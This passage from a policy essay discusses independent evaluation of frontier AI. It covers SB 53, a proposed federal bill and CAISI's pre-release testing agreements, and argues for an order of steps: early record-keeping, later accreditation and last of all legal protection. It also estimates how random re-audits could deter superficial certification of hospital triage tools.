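Few of these ideas are law. The Federation counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among recent laws that are making assessment central to AI governance, but SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. California's legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, and developers have to disclose only how far they used outside evaluators.

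Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would establish federal oversight of the most advanced AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". The text dates from July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. The clearinghouse is still a proposal.

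### What government still has to do, and when

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that government assessment of advanced AI models could be faster and more independent than private assessment. It was examining a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate these models before release, alongside private assessors. The institute noted that someone would have to build the private industry from scratch, and that there are only about five leading developers. An assessor with five clients of similar size would lose a fifth of its income if one left, so it would find it hard to deliver bad news.

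CAISI already does some of this work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, however, developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so CAISI would need enough staff to finish its evaluations in time.

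Formal accreditation can come after a market for private assessment has formed. American company auditors had practised for more than a century before Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service has been accrediting firms that already certify AI management systems. Accreditors learn by watching assessors work, so they have little to examine until assessors have clients. In the meantime, hospitals can buy private tests of triage tools as long as nobody treats the results as an official guarantee.

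Other public work has to come earlier, because private firms depend on it from the start. Courts need logs from the time of the injury, insurers need records of past errors, and a private regulator can't show that it met a target unless hospitals count missed strokes the same way. The ministry can require hospitals and developers to keep these records before it has its own laboratory. If it waits until the market has matured, the records of the tools' first years may no longer exist.

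Legal protection for certified companies should come last. Under Ball's plan and the original SB 813, a certificate weakens some of the claims that people could otherwise bring. If the certificate is unreliable, people lose some legal recourse and get nothing useful in return. A legislature should therefore protect certified companies only after an independent comparison shows that certified tools do better than uncertified ones.

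The ministry's first five testers could do that without assessing every product. Suppose private auditors certify the triage tools and the testers repeat one audit in five, chosen at random. An auditor who saves £60,000 by doing a superficial audit, and passes a bad tool as a result, has a 20% chance of getting caught. Cheating stops being profitable if the penalty is more than £300,000, and losing the right to certify would cost most specialist firms more than that. But the testers would need their own patient records, a right to examine the tools, and enough testing skill to recognise a bad audit.
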